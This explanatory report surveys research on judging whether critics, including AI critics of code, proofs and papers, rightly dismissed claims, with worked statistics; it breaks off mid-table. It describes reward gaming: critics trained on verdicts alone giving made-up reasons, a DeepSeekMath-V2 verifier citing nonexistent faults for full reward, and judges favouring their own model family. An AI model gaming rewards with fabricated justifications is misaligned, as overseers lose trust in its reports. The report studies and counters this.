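# Second-order annotation: judging whether a critic was right to dismiss a claim

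## What it means to judge a dismissal

Second-order annotation means labelling judgments rather than the things judged. One party makes a claim, a critic rejects it and gives reasons, and a third party decides whether the rejection was warranted. AI developers collect such labels to train models that criticise other models' answers. Scientific conferences use them to assess peer reviewers, and social media platforms use them to decide which user-written fact-checks to show. Researchers also use them to settle debates they stage between AI models.

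A critic can reach the correct verdict for a false reason, and whoever judges the dismissal must still mark it as warranted or unwarranted. This happened in a test of code that describes circuits, which engineers check against a written specification before they build anything. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave modules of such code to twelve language models and asked whether each module was correct or buggy. One module had a faulty reset, the signal that returns a circuit to its starting state. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, correctly dismissed the module as buggy, but the defect they named was a legal language construct, and neither mentioned the reset.

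The claim here is that the module meets its specification. Elsewhere it may be an answer, a proof, a scientific paper or a post. A judgment about a claim is a first-order label. The models' verdict of "buggy" is one, and so is the simulator result that showed Mahmud the module failed. A dismissal is a critic's verdict that people should reject the claim, together with the critic's reasons, and each specific fault the critic alleges is an objection. A second-order label is a judgment about the critic's judgment. Second-order labels can themselves be judged. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assess critiques point by point, then checked its assessments against postgraduate students' labels.

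### Four questions under one label

A rater who marks a dismissal "warranted" may mean that the critic's verdict is correct, that the objection is real, that the objection is serious enough to justify rejecting the claim, or that the critic addressed what the speaker actually said.

A correct verdict most often lacks a real objection behind it when the critic rejects claims too readily. Someone who rejects nearly everything will also reject nearly every false claim, sometimes for no good reason. Mahmud reviewed all 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly flagged a module as buggy, and found that 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. A critic can just as easily find a real fault and reach the wrong verdict, for example by rejecting a sound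 proof because of a mislabelled variable.

Some objections do not imply that the claim is false. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a proposal for testing AI models through critiques of their answers, allows three types of objection. The critic may allege that the answer contains an error, that the question is defective (for example, because it has two incompatible readings), or that the answer omits so many steps that nobody can check it with reasonable effort. A reader may be right to reject an answer that omits too many steps, even if it is true.

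Whether a fault exists and how much it matters are separate questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first judged whether the issue exists in the paper. If it did, they judged whether it was significant, and if it had some significance, whether the reviewer gave enough evidence. For the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, 92% of the criticisms were correct on average, but only 48% were also highly significant and well supported. "Significant" meant that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, which is a much lower bar than justifying its rejection.

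Some critics attack something the speaker never said, or miss what the speaker did say. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, asked 15 graduate students to examine reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. About 26% of the reviewers' questions were already answered in the paper, and 15% of the alleged weaknesses were wrong about the paper or rested on a false premise about it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, had a language model check reviews from NeurIPS 2021, another machine-learning conference, against 101 of the papers. The model found passages that refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms. For example, one reviewer was "surprised to see no mention of" an earlier study that the paper discusses. The 18% may be too high, because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions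 of the papers, which may include material added in response to the reviews.

The same failure was subtler in Mahmud's tests. Some models rejected correct modules for breaking rules about timing or coding style. The modules did break these rules, but the rules were not in the specification.

Lumping the questions together makes raters disagree for reasons that have little to do with the facts. Ryu and colleagues noticed that a single alleged weakness often mixes true and false premises, and that each annotator silently decided which premise mattered most. They split each argument into its premises and had humans and models score them one by one. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then agreed more closely with the human labels, with its F1 score rising from 0.14 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1.

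In the most useful sense of the word, a dismissal is "warranted" when the objection is real and serious enough to justify rejecting the claim. An objection to something the speaker never said fails this test because the fault is not in the claim. A dismissal can also reach the correct verdict and still be unwarranted, as when GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 dismissed a broken module.

### Gold labels and agreement

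Researchers measure the accuracy of second-order raters by comparing their judgments with gold labels. A gold label is one that researchers treat as correct because it rests on a proof, a test, a deliberately planted error, or a verdict on which experts agreed.

Gold labels can be wrong. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, and later found that in six pairs the "buggy" module failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models had seemed to miss. Planted errors are also a problem because they are too easy to catch. On the same 42 designs, the twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a critic tested on planted errors looks safer than it is. A simulator can show that a module fails, but not that the critic's explanation of the failure is right, so Mahmud had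 to use other judges for that.

When experts supply the gold label, it is a compromise between their judgments. In the study by Ryu and colleagues, three annotators independently scored each point on a five-point scale and looked again at points where their scores differed by two or more. In most cases, the median became the final label. For one point, a reviewer had asked whether ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, could sample several runs and take the majority action. Two annotators gave the question a 2, meaning that the paper already answers it, and the third gave it a 5, meaning that it does not. The final label was 2, so anyone who trains or tests a model on that label will not see that one annotator disagreed.

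How far raters agree is therefore worth knowing, but the raw percentage can flatter them. Two raters who each answer "real" nine times out of ten will agree on most objections even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their own rates of "real" and "not real". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

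Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate each of 908 criticisms. The two raters agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, yet kappa was only 0.28. The following invented counts for 100 objections give nearly the same agreement and kappa, and show how agreement can be high while kappa is low.

| | Rater B: real | Rater B: not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: real | 82 | 7 | 89 |
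| Rater A: not real | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The raters agree on 82 + 4 = 86 objections, so p_o is 0.86. By chance they would agree on a proportion p_e of 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.804, which makes kappa about 0.28. Kappa depends heavily on how chance is defined. If chance means two people tossing fair coins, one of the definitions in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, then p_e is 0.5 and kappa for the same table is 0.72. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers and is 0.82 for their scientists.

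That is reasonable if the aim is to describe the ratings as a whole. But someone auditing critics mostly wants to catch bad objections, and the raters in the table often disagree about those. When one rater says an objection isn't real, the other agrees 4 times out of 11. The scientists disagreed more often about an objection's significance than about its correctness, agreeing on significance in 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.31.

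### A thousand claims

To see the effect of second-order labels, suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a critic dismisses 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. (The second figure is realistic, since Mahmud's twelve models, taken together, rejected 24% of the correct modules.) Second-order raters then judge each dismissal and are right 85% of the time. For simplicity, they judge only the verdict, so they should uphold a dismissal exactly when the claim is false.

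| | False claims | True claims | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Dismissed by the critic | 240 | 140 | 380 | 63% |
| Upheld, raters check everything | 204 | 21 | 225 | 91% |
| Upheld, raters check half | 222 | 80.5 | 302.5 | 73% |

In 63% of the critic's 380 dismissals, the claim was false. The raters upheld 225 of the dismissals, and the claim was false in 91% of those. That is a large gain from raters who are wrong about one case in seven, although they also overturned 36 correct dismissals.

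In the last row, the raters accept half of the dismissals without checking them. The share of upheld dismissals that target a false claim drops to about 73%, and most of the gain is lost.

Agreement between raters would not reveal the drop. If two raters check every dismissal, are each right 85% of the time, and err independently, they agree on about 75% of the dismissals, with a kappa of 0.47. If both instead accept the same half unread, such as those that arrive on a busy afternoon, their agreement rises to 87% and kappa to 0.61. Both measures improve while the labels get worse, because the raters always agree on the dismissals they both accept unread.

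In either scenario, 60 of the false claims were never dismissed, so raters cannot find them by labelling dismissals, however carefully they work.

The same blind spot exists for single objections, and in peer review it seems to be very large. Liu and colleagues studied 298 NeurIPS papers that two separate committees had both reviewed. To estimate how many issues nobody had raised, they used a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If most species turn up only once, there are probably many more that the survey didn't find. In the reviews, 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. A paper's reviewers together raised 27 distinct issues on average, while the estimated pool for a typical paper was about 90. One reviewer covers about 6% of that pool. Not every missing issue would hold up, but many presumably would. In Kim and colleagues' study, about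 a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct.

Sun and colleagues try to score omissions directly. Besides precision (the share of a critique's statements that are factual), they measure recall (the share of points in a reference critique that the critique also covers). But GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, so recall doesn't penalize a critic for missing points that GPT-4 also missed.

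### When the supervisor is also a critic

A second-order label is meant to supervise a judgment but is also a judgment, often by someone with the same training and habits as the critic, who may share the critic's faults. Mahmud's main judges of the models' explanations were GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were also among the twelve reviewers. They agreed on 93% of the items, with a kappa of 0.54, and each rated explanations from its own family of models more favourably, by up to nine percentage points. A human then checked all 50 explanations labelled as false claims about the code and confirmed 48, but there was no such check for explanations that the judges had wrongly let pass.

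At NeurIPS, a senior reviewer called the area chair reads the reviews and writes a note on the decision. Liu and colleagues found that 57% of issues raised by three or more reviewers appeared in the note, compared with 6% of issues raised by one reviewer, and that whether an issue was correct made no difference to whether it appeared.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* defines a critique as an allegation plus a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test. A critique counts as valid when a given verifier with a given budget upholds the witness, so a bad critique is valid by definition if the verifier mistakenly upholds its witness. A good witness is meant to make such mistakes rare.

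There are five proposed answers to the problem of judging whether a critic was right to dismiss a claim. The first relies on the view that checking an objection is easier than finding one. The other four are to train critics on criticism that people have graded, to let critic and author argue before a judge, to pay raters by how well they predict each other, and to trust a rating when people from opposed camps both give it. The opposing view is that reviews of reviews mostly repeat the faults of reviews. The two sides disagree about whether second-order raters check the critic's work or defer to it, whether there is a right answer when experts disagree, and who should rate the second-order raters.

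## The case that checking an objection is easier than finding one

To find a fault in a proof, someone has to search all of it without knowing whether there is a fault or what kind it might be, but checking an alleged fault only requires looking at one place and answering one question. If checking is much easier than finding, raters can judge dismissals accurately even when they could not have judged the claims without the critic's help, and they can supervise critics who know more than they do.

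In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined 200 AI-written solutions that mathematicians had already marked step by step. One solution that the mathematicians had marked valid concerned a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It asserted that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the bottom half then cut vertically. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, and only two of the three rectangles have a corner there. The mathematicians missed the error, but anyone can check the counterexample by drawing it.

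Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) built on the same idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, writing that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". They trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Contractors marked whether each criticism was valid and helpful, which is a second-order label, and the training data included more than 41,000 of these labels. In the main experiment, labellers listed the faults in a summary, and those who were also shown eight criticisms from a model listed about 50% more. When a writer had deliberately planted a fault, labellers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The help could have made labellers accept bad criticisms, so these writers also judged whether the labellers' criticisms were valid. They approved 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made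 without.

One result counts against the idea. Labellers who compared two criticisms agreed about which was more helpful around 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. But ranking criticisms partly means judging how much each one matters, and the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study agreed less about a criticism's importance than about whether it was correct.

### From one level to the next

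Saunders and colleagues also drew an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. Let V(a, c) be true when a person who sees answer a and criticism c recognises that c is a real fault. A good answer is then one that no criticism can defeat:

there is an a such that, for every c, V(a, c) is false

A model searches for criticisms, and the person only has to check them. If a criticism is too hard for the person to check, another model can criticise it, and the person judges that second criticism instead. In theory, each added level lets the person judge harder problems. But this argument assumes that the person can check the last criticism, so it isn't evidence that people find checking easy.

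Their co-author Jan Leike described the same scheme to researchers in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and openly discussed its limitations. The rule that checking is easier has exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. To show that a program has a bug, a critic may need to write a complicated test, which may itself have bugs, so someone has to check the test first. At higher levels, people rely on assistants whose work they cannot judge directly, and Leike did not know how they would tell when to trust those assistants. He still held that research, including AI safety research, is easier to evaluate than to produce.

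### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and whether the level above that is easier still. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators. The participants worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions: school mathematics, English reading, Chinese reading, and two kinds of reasoning from China's civil service exam.

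At each level, a critic compares two outputs from the level below. First, two people answer a question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both answers, assesses them, and answers the question. A second-order critic reads the question, both answers and two such critiques, assesses the critiques, and also answers the question. At the third level, someone reads all of this and two critiques of critiques.

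On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. It also rose at both steps on the other four sets. People became more confident as they moved from answers to critiques of critiques, and on four of the five sets they took less time.

However, a critique of critiques draws on five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgment. A vote among five people who each answer the question will also usually beat one person's answer. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with votes that took about as much effort. One critique of critiques takes about as much effort as a vote among five answers, or a vote among three critics who have each read the same two answers.

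| Accuracy (%) | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

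Accuracy in mathematics rose by 24 points. A vote among five answers accounts for 16 of these, a vote among critics adds 5, and the critique of critiques adds 4. On the other sets, the critique of critiques beat the vote among critics by between 0 and 3 points. One question in 64 is worth 1.6 points, so even the 4-point gain in mathematics comes to fewer than three questions.

The second-order critics did more than follow the majority. If they had only counted the four answers in front of them, they would have scored 81% in mathematics rather than 91%. Wen and colleagues tried the third level on two sets. It scored 67% in English reading and 94% in mathematics, about 4 and 3 points better, respectively, than the best vote of equal effort.

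A more basic problem is that the experiment scored answers to the original question at every level, not judgments of critics. The guidelines allowed a second-order critic to disagree with both critics and argue for another answer, so someone who misjudged both of them but solved the problem counted as correct. The results therefore measure how well people answer questions after reading other people's attempts, which is related to second-order accuracy but not the same.

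At each level, the judge also has more to read than at the level below, so the task gets easier and the information increases at the same time. The second experiment shows how much the information can matter. The same people judged material written by two versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the people did.

| Accuracy (%) | People alone | Model's own answers | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People at the third level |
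|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In the last row, people who scored 34% alone scored 67% when they judged the larger model's answers. They would have scored about 66% by copying the model, so this gain is weak evidence that checking is easier than finding. The other rows are more encouraging, with people beating the model's answers by 5 to 7 points. At the third level, accuracy fell in three of the four settings. Each drop amounts to only one to three questions, so the drops don't show that a third level reduces accuracy, but they also don't support the claim that every further level is easier.

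Wen and colleagues offer three explanations for the gains: higher levels draw attention from details to general principles, earlier critiques structure the problem, and people are better at comparing two things than at rating one. The original argument gives a different reason, that the rater's job is easier because it narrows to a single detail. To test whether the gains come from an easier task or from more information, an experiment could give one group two answers and two critiques, and another group four answers, so that both have a similar amount to read.

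Language models gained little from higher levels of critique. Wen and colleagues ran the same procedure with two small models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions the models usually got wrong. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen scored 32% with answers, 35% with critiques, 35% with critiques of critiques and 36% at the third level. On graduate-level science questions and questions about common misconceptions, Gemma did worse at the second level than at the first. When Qwen had to judge one right answer and one wrong one, it reached the right answer 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right answer 1% of the time.

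Much stronger models now exist, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do today. They do show how a second-order rater can fail, by agreeing when its inputs agree and guessing when they don't.

### Splitting the search from the check

Nie and colleagues at Stanford tested the asymmetry more directly. They built a system called OSVerify because AI systems write more candidate proofs than mathematicians can read, and most are wrong. OSVerify rejects some proofs and passes the rest to an expert, and it separates searching for faults from checking them.

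A proposer splits the solution in two, and usually each half in two again, then looks for faults in the whole and in each part. Since its job is to miss as little as possible, it also raises many bad objections. A validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one objection, and checks whether the fault exists. It labels the objection NOT-REAL if the fault doesn't exist, MINOR if the fault exists but doesn't invalidate the solution, and SUBSTANTIAL if it does. In this report's terms, a SUBSTANTIAL objection warrants dismissing the solution.

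The system runs the validator 16 times on each objection and records how often the label is SUBSTANTIAL. A solution's score is the highest score of any objection to it:

s(x, y) = max over e of P(the validator labels e SUBSTANTIAL)

Here x is the problem, y the solution and e an objection. OSVerify rejects the solution if s reaches a chosen threshold. Taking the maximum makes sense because one fatal fault invalidates a proof, but it also means that one mistake by the validator is enough to get a correct proof rejected. Suppose a correct proof draws five bad objections, and the validator has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming each one. If the mistakes are independent, the proof has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of rejection.

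Nie and colleagues therefore cap the share of valid solutions that the system may reject, and only then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. Plain accuracy would be a poor target. If one candidate in twenty is valid, a system that rejects everything is right 95% of the time and never finds a proof. The cost to the experts, measured as the number of solutions they must read for each valid one they receive, is:

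1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

In this formula, p is the share of candidate solutions that are valid, TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of invalid solutions that the system rejects, and FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of valid ones that it rejects. If p is 5% and FNR is capped at 5%, experts read about 13 solutions for each valid one when the system catches 38% of the invalid solutions, and about 7 when it catches 70%.

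Those two percentages come from one of the tests. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler method, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system counts the votes to reject. They deliberately used a fairly weak model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The problems came from the Putnam competition for university students, Hard2Verify (the set with the rectangle problem) and First Proof, a project with research-level problems. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

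| | Invalid / valid solutions | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, experts would have had 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than with voting. The reduction rose to 57% after Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 labelled objections. With another model, GPT-5 mini, OSVerify again did much better than voting on the Putnam and First Proof problems, but on Hard2Verify it raised the share only from 83% to 86%.

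More computation does not explain the gain. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes on whole Putnam solutions from 16 to 64, voting still rejected about 40% of the invalid solutions. With equal budgets of about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solution, voting rejected 41% and OSVerify rejected 86%. This control is stronger than any in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where the advantage nearly disappeared once effort was equal.

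The two kinds of judgment can also be compared directly using AUROC, the probability that a rater gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad item than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. On the First Proof problems, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.68 when it judged whether whole solutions were invalid, and 0.90 when it judged whether specific objections were SUBSTANTIAL.

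The real gap is probably smaller. Humans labelled the solutions, but another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the objections. If the two models make the same mistakes, the score for objections is too high. The two scores also come from different items, and a proposer that raises objections freely may produce many that are easy to reject. The rejection rates in the table are better evidence because they rest on whole-solution judgments that human experts made or confirmed.

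The table has two weaknesses. Each set has only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so a 5% cap allows one or two false rejections. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same solutions used for the test, which makes every method look better than it would in use. They checked this by setting the threshold on 100 other Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 78% of the invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected nothing.

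The number of tokens a model generates is a rough measure of effort. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b generated about 28,000 tokens to divide up one solution and search it for faults, and an estimated 1,400 to check one objection once. Running 16 checks per objection to make the result reliable uses up much of that saving.

The validator can also give false objections high ratings. When no false rejections were allowed, the untrained gpt-oss-120b version could not reject any invalid Putnam solutions, because it had rated an objection to at least one correct proof as highly as any real fault. After training, it rejected 86% of them under the same limit, so the ability to check objections improves with training. Training critics with meta-verification relies on the same ability, because another judge must check whether the reported faults exist and justify the critic's score.

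Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after corrections, so a rater who asked only whether the mistakes existed would have wrongly upheld 11 dismissals.

### When there is one place to look

The argument works best when a judge can verify the fault in a wrong answer from a short excerpt, as with a slip in algebra or a contradiction between two sentences. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* calls a field "witness-admitting" if its wrong answers have faults of this kind. A judge who can't certify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether line 12 follows from line 11.

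In the benchmark's test of whether weak judges are good enough for this, eight language models wrote mathematics questions and criticised each other's answers. When the AI judges did not all agree on a dispute, people with master's degrees or doctorates settled it. Each model then replaced the humans as judge. Even with GPT-3.5, the weakest at answering, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.98). This is encouraging, but a ranking of eight models can stay nearly the same even when many verdicts on individual objections are wrong. The judges could also read an exchange between the critic and a defender of the answer, so the debate may partly explain the result.

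Objections that something is missing are harder to check. One solution in Hard2Verify proved only half of what the problem required. The mathematicians who marked it step by step found every step correct, so it counted as valid until Nie and colleagues noticed that an argument of more than a page was absent. Because such an objection points to no particular line, a rater must search the whole solution to make sure the argument does not appear in another form. Nie and colleagues' instructions to the validator require this search.

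How much text a rater has to search depends on the claim. Many of the criticisms in Saunders and colleagues' experiments were about omissions, such as a summary that failed to mention that a story takes place in a video game. Those are easy to check because a summary is only a paragraph long. Confirming that a 30-page paper never discusses some earlier study takes much more work. Refuting such an objection can be easy, though, since one quotation from the paper is enough. So when an objection is about an omission, the evidence that can be quoted often favors the author, and a rater who hears only from the critic may never see it.

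A rater also cannot always tell how serious a fault is from the passage where it occurs. Nie and colleagues had to give the validator a different standard for each set of problems. For Hard2Verify, a missing argument that is needed and not routine is SUBSTANTIAL, even if the final answer is right. For First Proof, where experts accept sketches, the same gap is MINOR as long as the solution outlines a coherent route and nothing shows that the route fails. The gap is equally real in both cases, but its label depends on a rule chosen beforehand.

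Some dismissals have no local evidence for or against them. A reviewer may reject a paper because its contribution is too small, or an essay because its argument as a whole is unconvincing, and a rater has to judge the entire work to check that verdict. The benchmark's designers warn against using their method where such dismissals are common, and they name ethical reasoning, creative writing and policy analysis as open questions. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change. Checking an objection to the plan may require answering a difficult economics question, which may itself depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so the check can be as hard as the original problem.

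## The case for training critics on graded criticism

OSVerify's validator became much better at checking objections after training on labelled examples. Developers can also train the critics that raise the objections, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many critiques, each critique receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded critiques more likely. A correct verdict is the easiest thing to reward, but rewarding only the verdict can encourage a critic to make up its reasons. The proposed remedy is to grade the reasons as well, and each of these grades is a second-order label. People do the grading at first, and models trained on their grades later take over.

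### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language models to choose the better of two responses and list their reasons. In one example, a user had asked for adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred the second response, partly because the first left out the product's name and was too long. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but cited its emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". It never checked the length, and its reasons matched none of the expert's four points. The stronger model o3 matched three.

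Over the whole test, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its reasons matched the human ones only about half as often. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Some of this mismatch is harmless, since a model can give a good reason that the human did not list.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewarding verdicts alone makes the problem worse. The researchers trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to choose between two responses. One version earned a reward for the right choice, and another earned it only if its explanation also matched a reference one. The table shows the larger model's results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

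| Qwen3-14B | Correct choices | Correct choices with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Reward for the choice | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Reward for choice and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Across two model sizes and three tests, training on choices alone raised the share of wrong reasons in five of six comparisons, while grading the reasons lowered it in all six. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other explanations matched them. It had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model tested, at 5.6%, so some reasons may have been marked wrong because they differed from Gemini's. Wang and colleagues used reasons written by people and found a similar effect. After training on verdicts alone, the model's reasons recovered 25% of the human ones, compared with 37% when the reward covered both verdicts and reasons.

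A judge that gives bad reasons for good verdicts can still harm a model trained with it. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that chose correctly about equally often. One gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and the other for 40%. They then used each judge to train another model. Both trained models earned steadily higher rewards, but the one trained with the worse reasoner deteriorated on outside tests while the other kept improving. Because the comparison involved only two judges, some other difference between them could explain the result.

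Some developers try to avoid grading reasons. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a critic of proofs whose reward depends on its verdict, with a second model to filter out garbled text. The second model does not check the mathematics, so fluent but made-up criticism gets through. Another approach is to test whether a critique helps. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a model reads the critique and revises the original answer several times, and the critique gets a higher reward when more of the revisions are correct. However, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) points out that a model may fix its answer after reading a vague or irrelevant critique. Its method therefore also judges whether the critique is relevant and useful, which means grading critiques again.

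### Human grades and CriticGPT

OpenAI trained an early critic of this kind, CriticGPT, on human ratings (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it omitted anything serious, whether it invented bugs or raised trivial points, and how good it was overall. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

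The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings did much worse. The contractors judged their own work less reliably, typically rating their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reread the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. CriticGPT directed people to faults the first rater had missed, but in about three-quarters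 of the cases the reported problem was either not real or not very serious.

This reflects a trade-off that McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and also to include an invented one. To control the balance, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

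predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer invented bugs and trivial points than equally thorough critiques from the model alone. But these people still invented more bugs than people who worked without CriticGPT.

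### Grading one statement at a time

An overall rating does not show which objection was bad. MetaCritique, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, divides a critique into single statements and marks each one. It combines precision p (accuracy) and recall r (coverage) into one score:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Suppose the reference critique makes seven points. A short critique makes three statements, all true, and covers two of the seven points, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.29 and its F1 is 0.44. A longer critique makes eight statements, of which six are true, and covers five points. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.73, so it scores higher overall despite its two false statements.

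These lengths are realistic. In Sun and colleagues' data, human critiques averaged 3.3 statements, model critiques 8.1 and GPT-4's reference critiques 7.0. A score that rewards coverage therefore favours the longer critiques that models write, but a rater who wants to know whether a dismissal is warranted may care more about precision.

GPT-4 judged whether single statements in critiques were true about as accurately as a postgraduate student who marked a sample. It was right about 89% of the statements in human critiques and 88% of those in model critiques, compared with 90% and 86% for the student. Without a reference answer to the original question, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 86% and 81%.

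Researchers still use this kind of score. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares a critique's statements with a checklist drawn from human feedback rather than a model-written critique. Each statement can match at most one item, so a critic can't earn credit for several points with one broad complaint.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and meta-verification

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic of mathematical proofs with a reward that depended partly on a grade for its reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to read a proof, describe any faults and give a score.

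At first, the verifier's reward was R_format × R_score. R_format is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 if not. R_score measures how close the verifier's score s′ is to the expert's score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This had a loophole. If an expert had scored a proof 0, the verifier could also score it 0, cite a nonexistent fault as the reason, and receive the full reward.

To close it, experts graded the verifier's reports. A report got 0 if all the faults it alleged were false, and 0.5 if only some were. It got 1 if every alleged fault was real, the score followed from the faults, and the wording was accurate. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which grades reports in the same way. Its grade, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

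R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the factors multiply, the reward is zero if any factor is zero. The table shows how this works for a proof that an expert scored 0, assuming the layout is correct.

| Verifier's report | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
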